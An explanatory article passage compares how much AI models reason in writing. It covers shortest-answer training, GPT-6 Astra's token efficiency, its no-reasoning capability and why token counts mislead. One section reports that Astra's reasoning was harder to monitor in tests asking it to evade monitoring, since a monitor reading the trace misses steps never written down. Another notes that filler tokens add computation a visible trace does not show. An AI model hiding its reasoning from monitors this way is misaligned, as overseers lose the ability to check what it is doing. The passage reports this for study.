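| Random right answers | 95.0 | 938 | 90.2 | 2,670 | 39.3 | 7,691 |
| Shortest right answers | 95.8 | 412 | 91.5 | 1,883 | 43.3 | 7,260 |
| Shortest, then further training | 95.8 | 385 | 91.6 | 1,732 | 46.0 | 6,427 |

Choosing the shortest correct answer during training cut token use by 56% on GSM8K, 29% on MATH-500 and only 6% on AIME. The model learned to save tokens mostly on easier problems, where it didn't need them. The accuracy gains are less certain, because the four-point gain on AIME is six more correct answers out of 150.

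None of the reasoning versions clearly beat the chat model on GSM8K. A student model trained on a teacher's long traces can write three times as much on easy questions and still get the same number right.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while using substantially fewer output tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 30.3%. On a newer set of flaws from June to August 2026, Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time and Sol 5.5%, and Astra again used far fewer tokens.

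OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's "ability to solve problems with fewer written steps". A monitor that reads the trace can't catch steps that Astra doesn't write down. Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks need.

The text Astra does write can be very dense. ARC Prize examined the notes the model kept while playing the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and found that it had made up a shorthand for each game. One note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. Other models do something similar, but ARC Prize thought Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense.

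Researchers have also tried to measure how much Astra can do without written reasoning. They gave it 37 benchmarks and estimated how long the tasks it gets right half the time would take a human. Their estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail at longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so there is hardly any data on where it starts to fail, and the first calculation gave a range from 13 minutes with no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which gave a range of 8 minutes to an hour. A critic replied that Astra might well solve some tasks of two to four hours, and that the data support only a figure above 8 minutes.

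The raw scores don't depend on that assumption. Without written reasoning, Astra got 89% right on GPQA Diamond, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5, and 77% on a set of competition math problems, compared with 39%. In 2025, gpt-oss-120b needed high reasoning effort to reach 80.1% on GPQA Diamond.

### Why token counts don't compare thinking across models

Models differ in how much work they do per token. Suppose a problem takes 24 additions and each written step takes 40 tokens. A model that does two additions per step writes 12 steps, or 480 tokens, while a model that does eight writes 3 steps, or 120 tokens. The second trace is a quarter as long because the model does more of the additions internally, without writing out the intermediate results.

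A shorter trace can still take more computation, because the arithmetic needed to produce each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the 72-billion-parameter model needed 4 steps and the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 14. If their steps were about equally long, the larger model did roughly 14 times as much arithmetic in total.

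A model can also do more computation without writing more output. When Astra was tested without written reasoning, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of the question raised its competition mathematics score by about 12 points. The numbers gave the network more positions at which to compute, as repeating "Let me think." did for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they were part of the question, so the thinking token count would still be zero.

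Models also split text into tokens differently, so Yang and colleagues recounted every model's output with Qwen2.5's tokenizer to compare lengths fairly. OpenAI hides o1-mini's reasoning, so they estimated its length by scaling OpenAI's token count by the ratio between the two counts of the visible answer. For example, if the visible answer is 250 tokens by OpenAI's count and 300 by Qwen's, a hidden trace of 5,000 OpenAI tokens counts as 6,000.

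The software around a model can also change how many tokens it uses. On the ARC-AGI-3 games that Astra solved under both of ARC Prize's setups, it used 49% fewer tokens when it could reuse its earlier reasoning than when it had only its notes.

Some of the gap in trace length between rival models therefore comes from how they write, rather than how much computation they do. Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index with far fewer tokens, but that doesn't show which model did more computation, because neither company publishes the size of its model.
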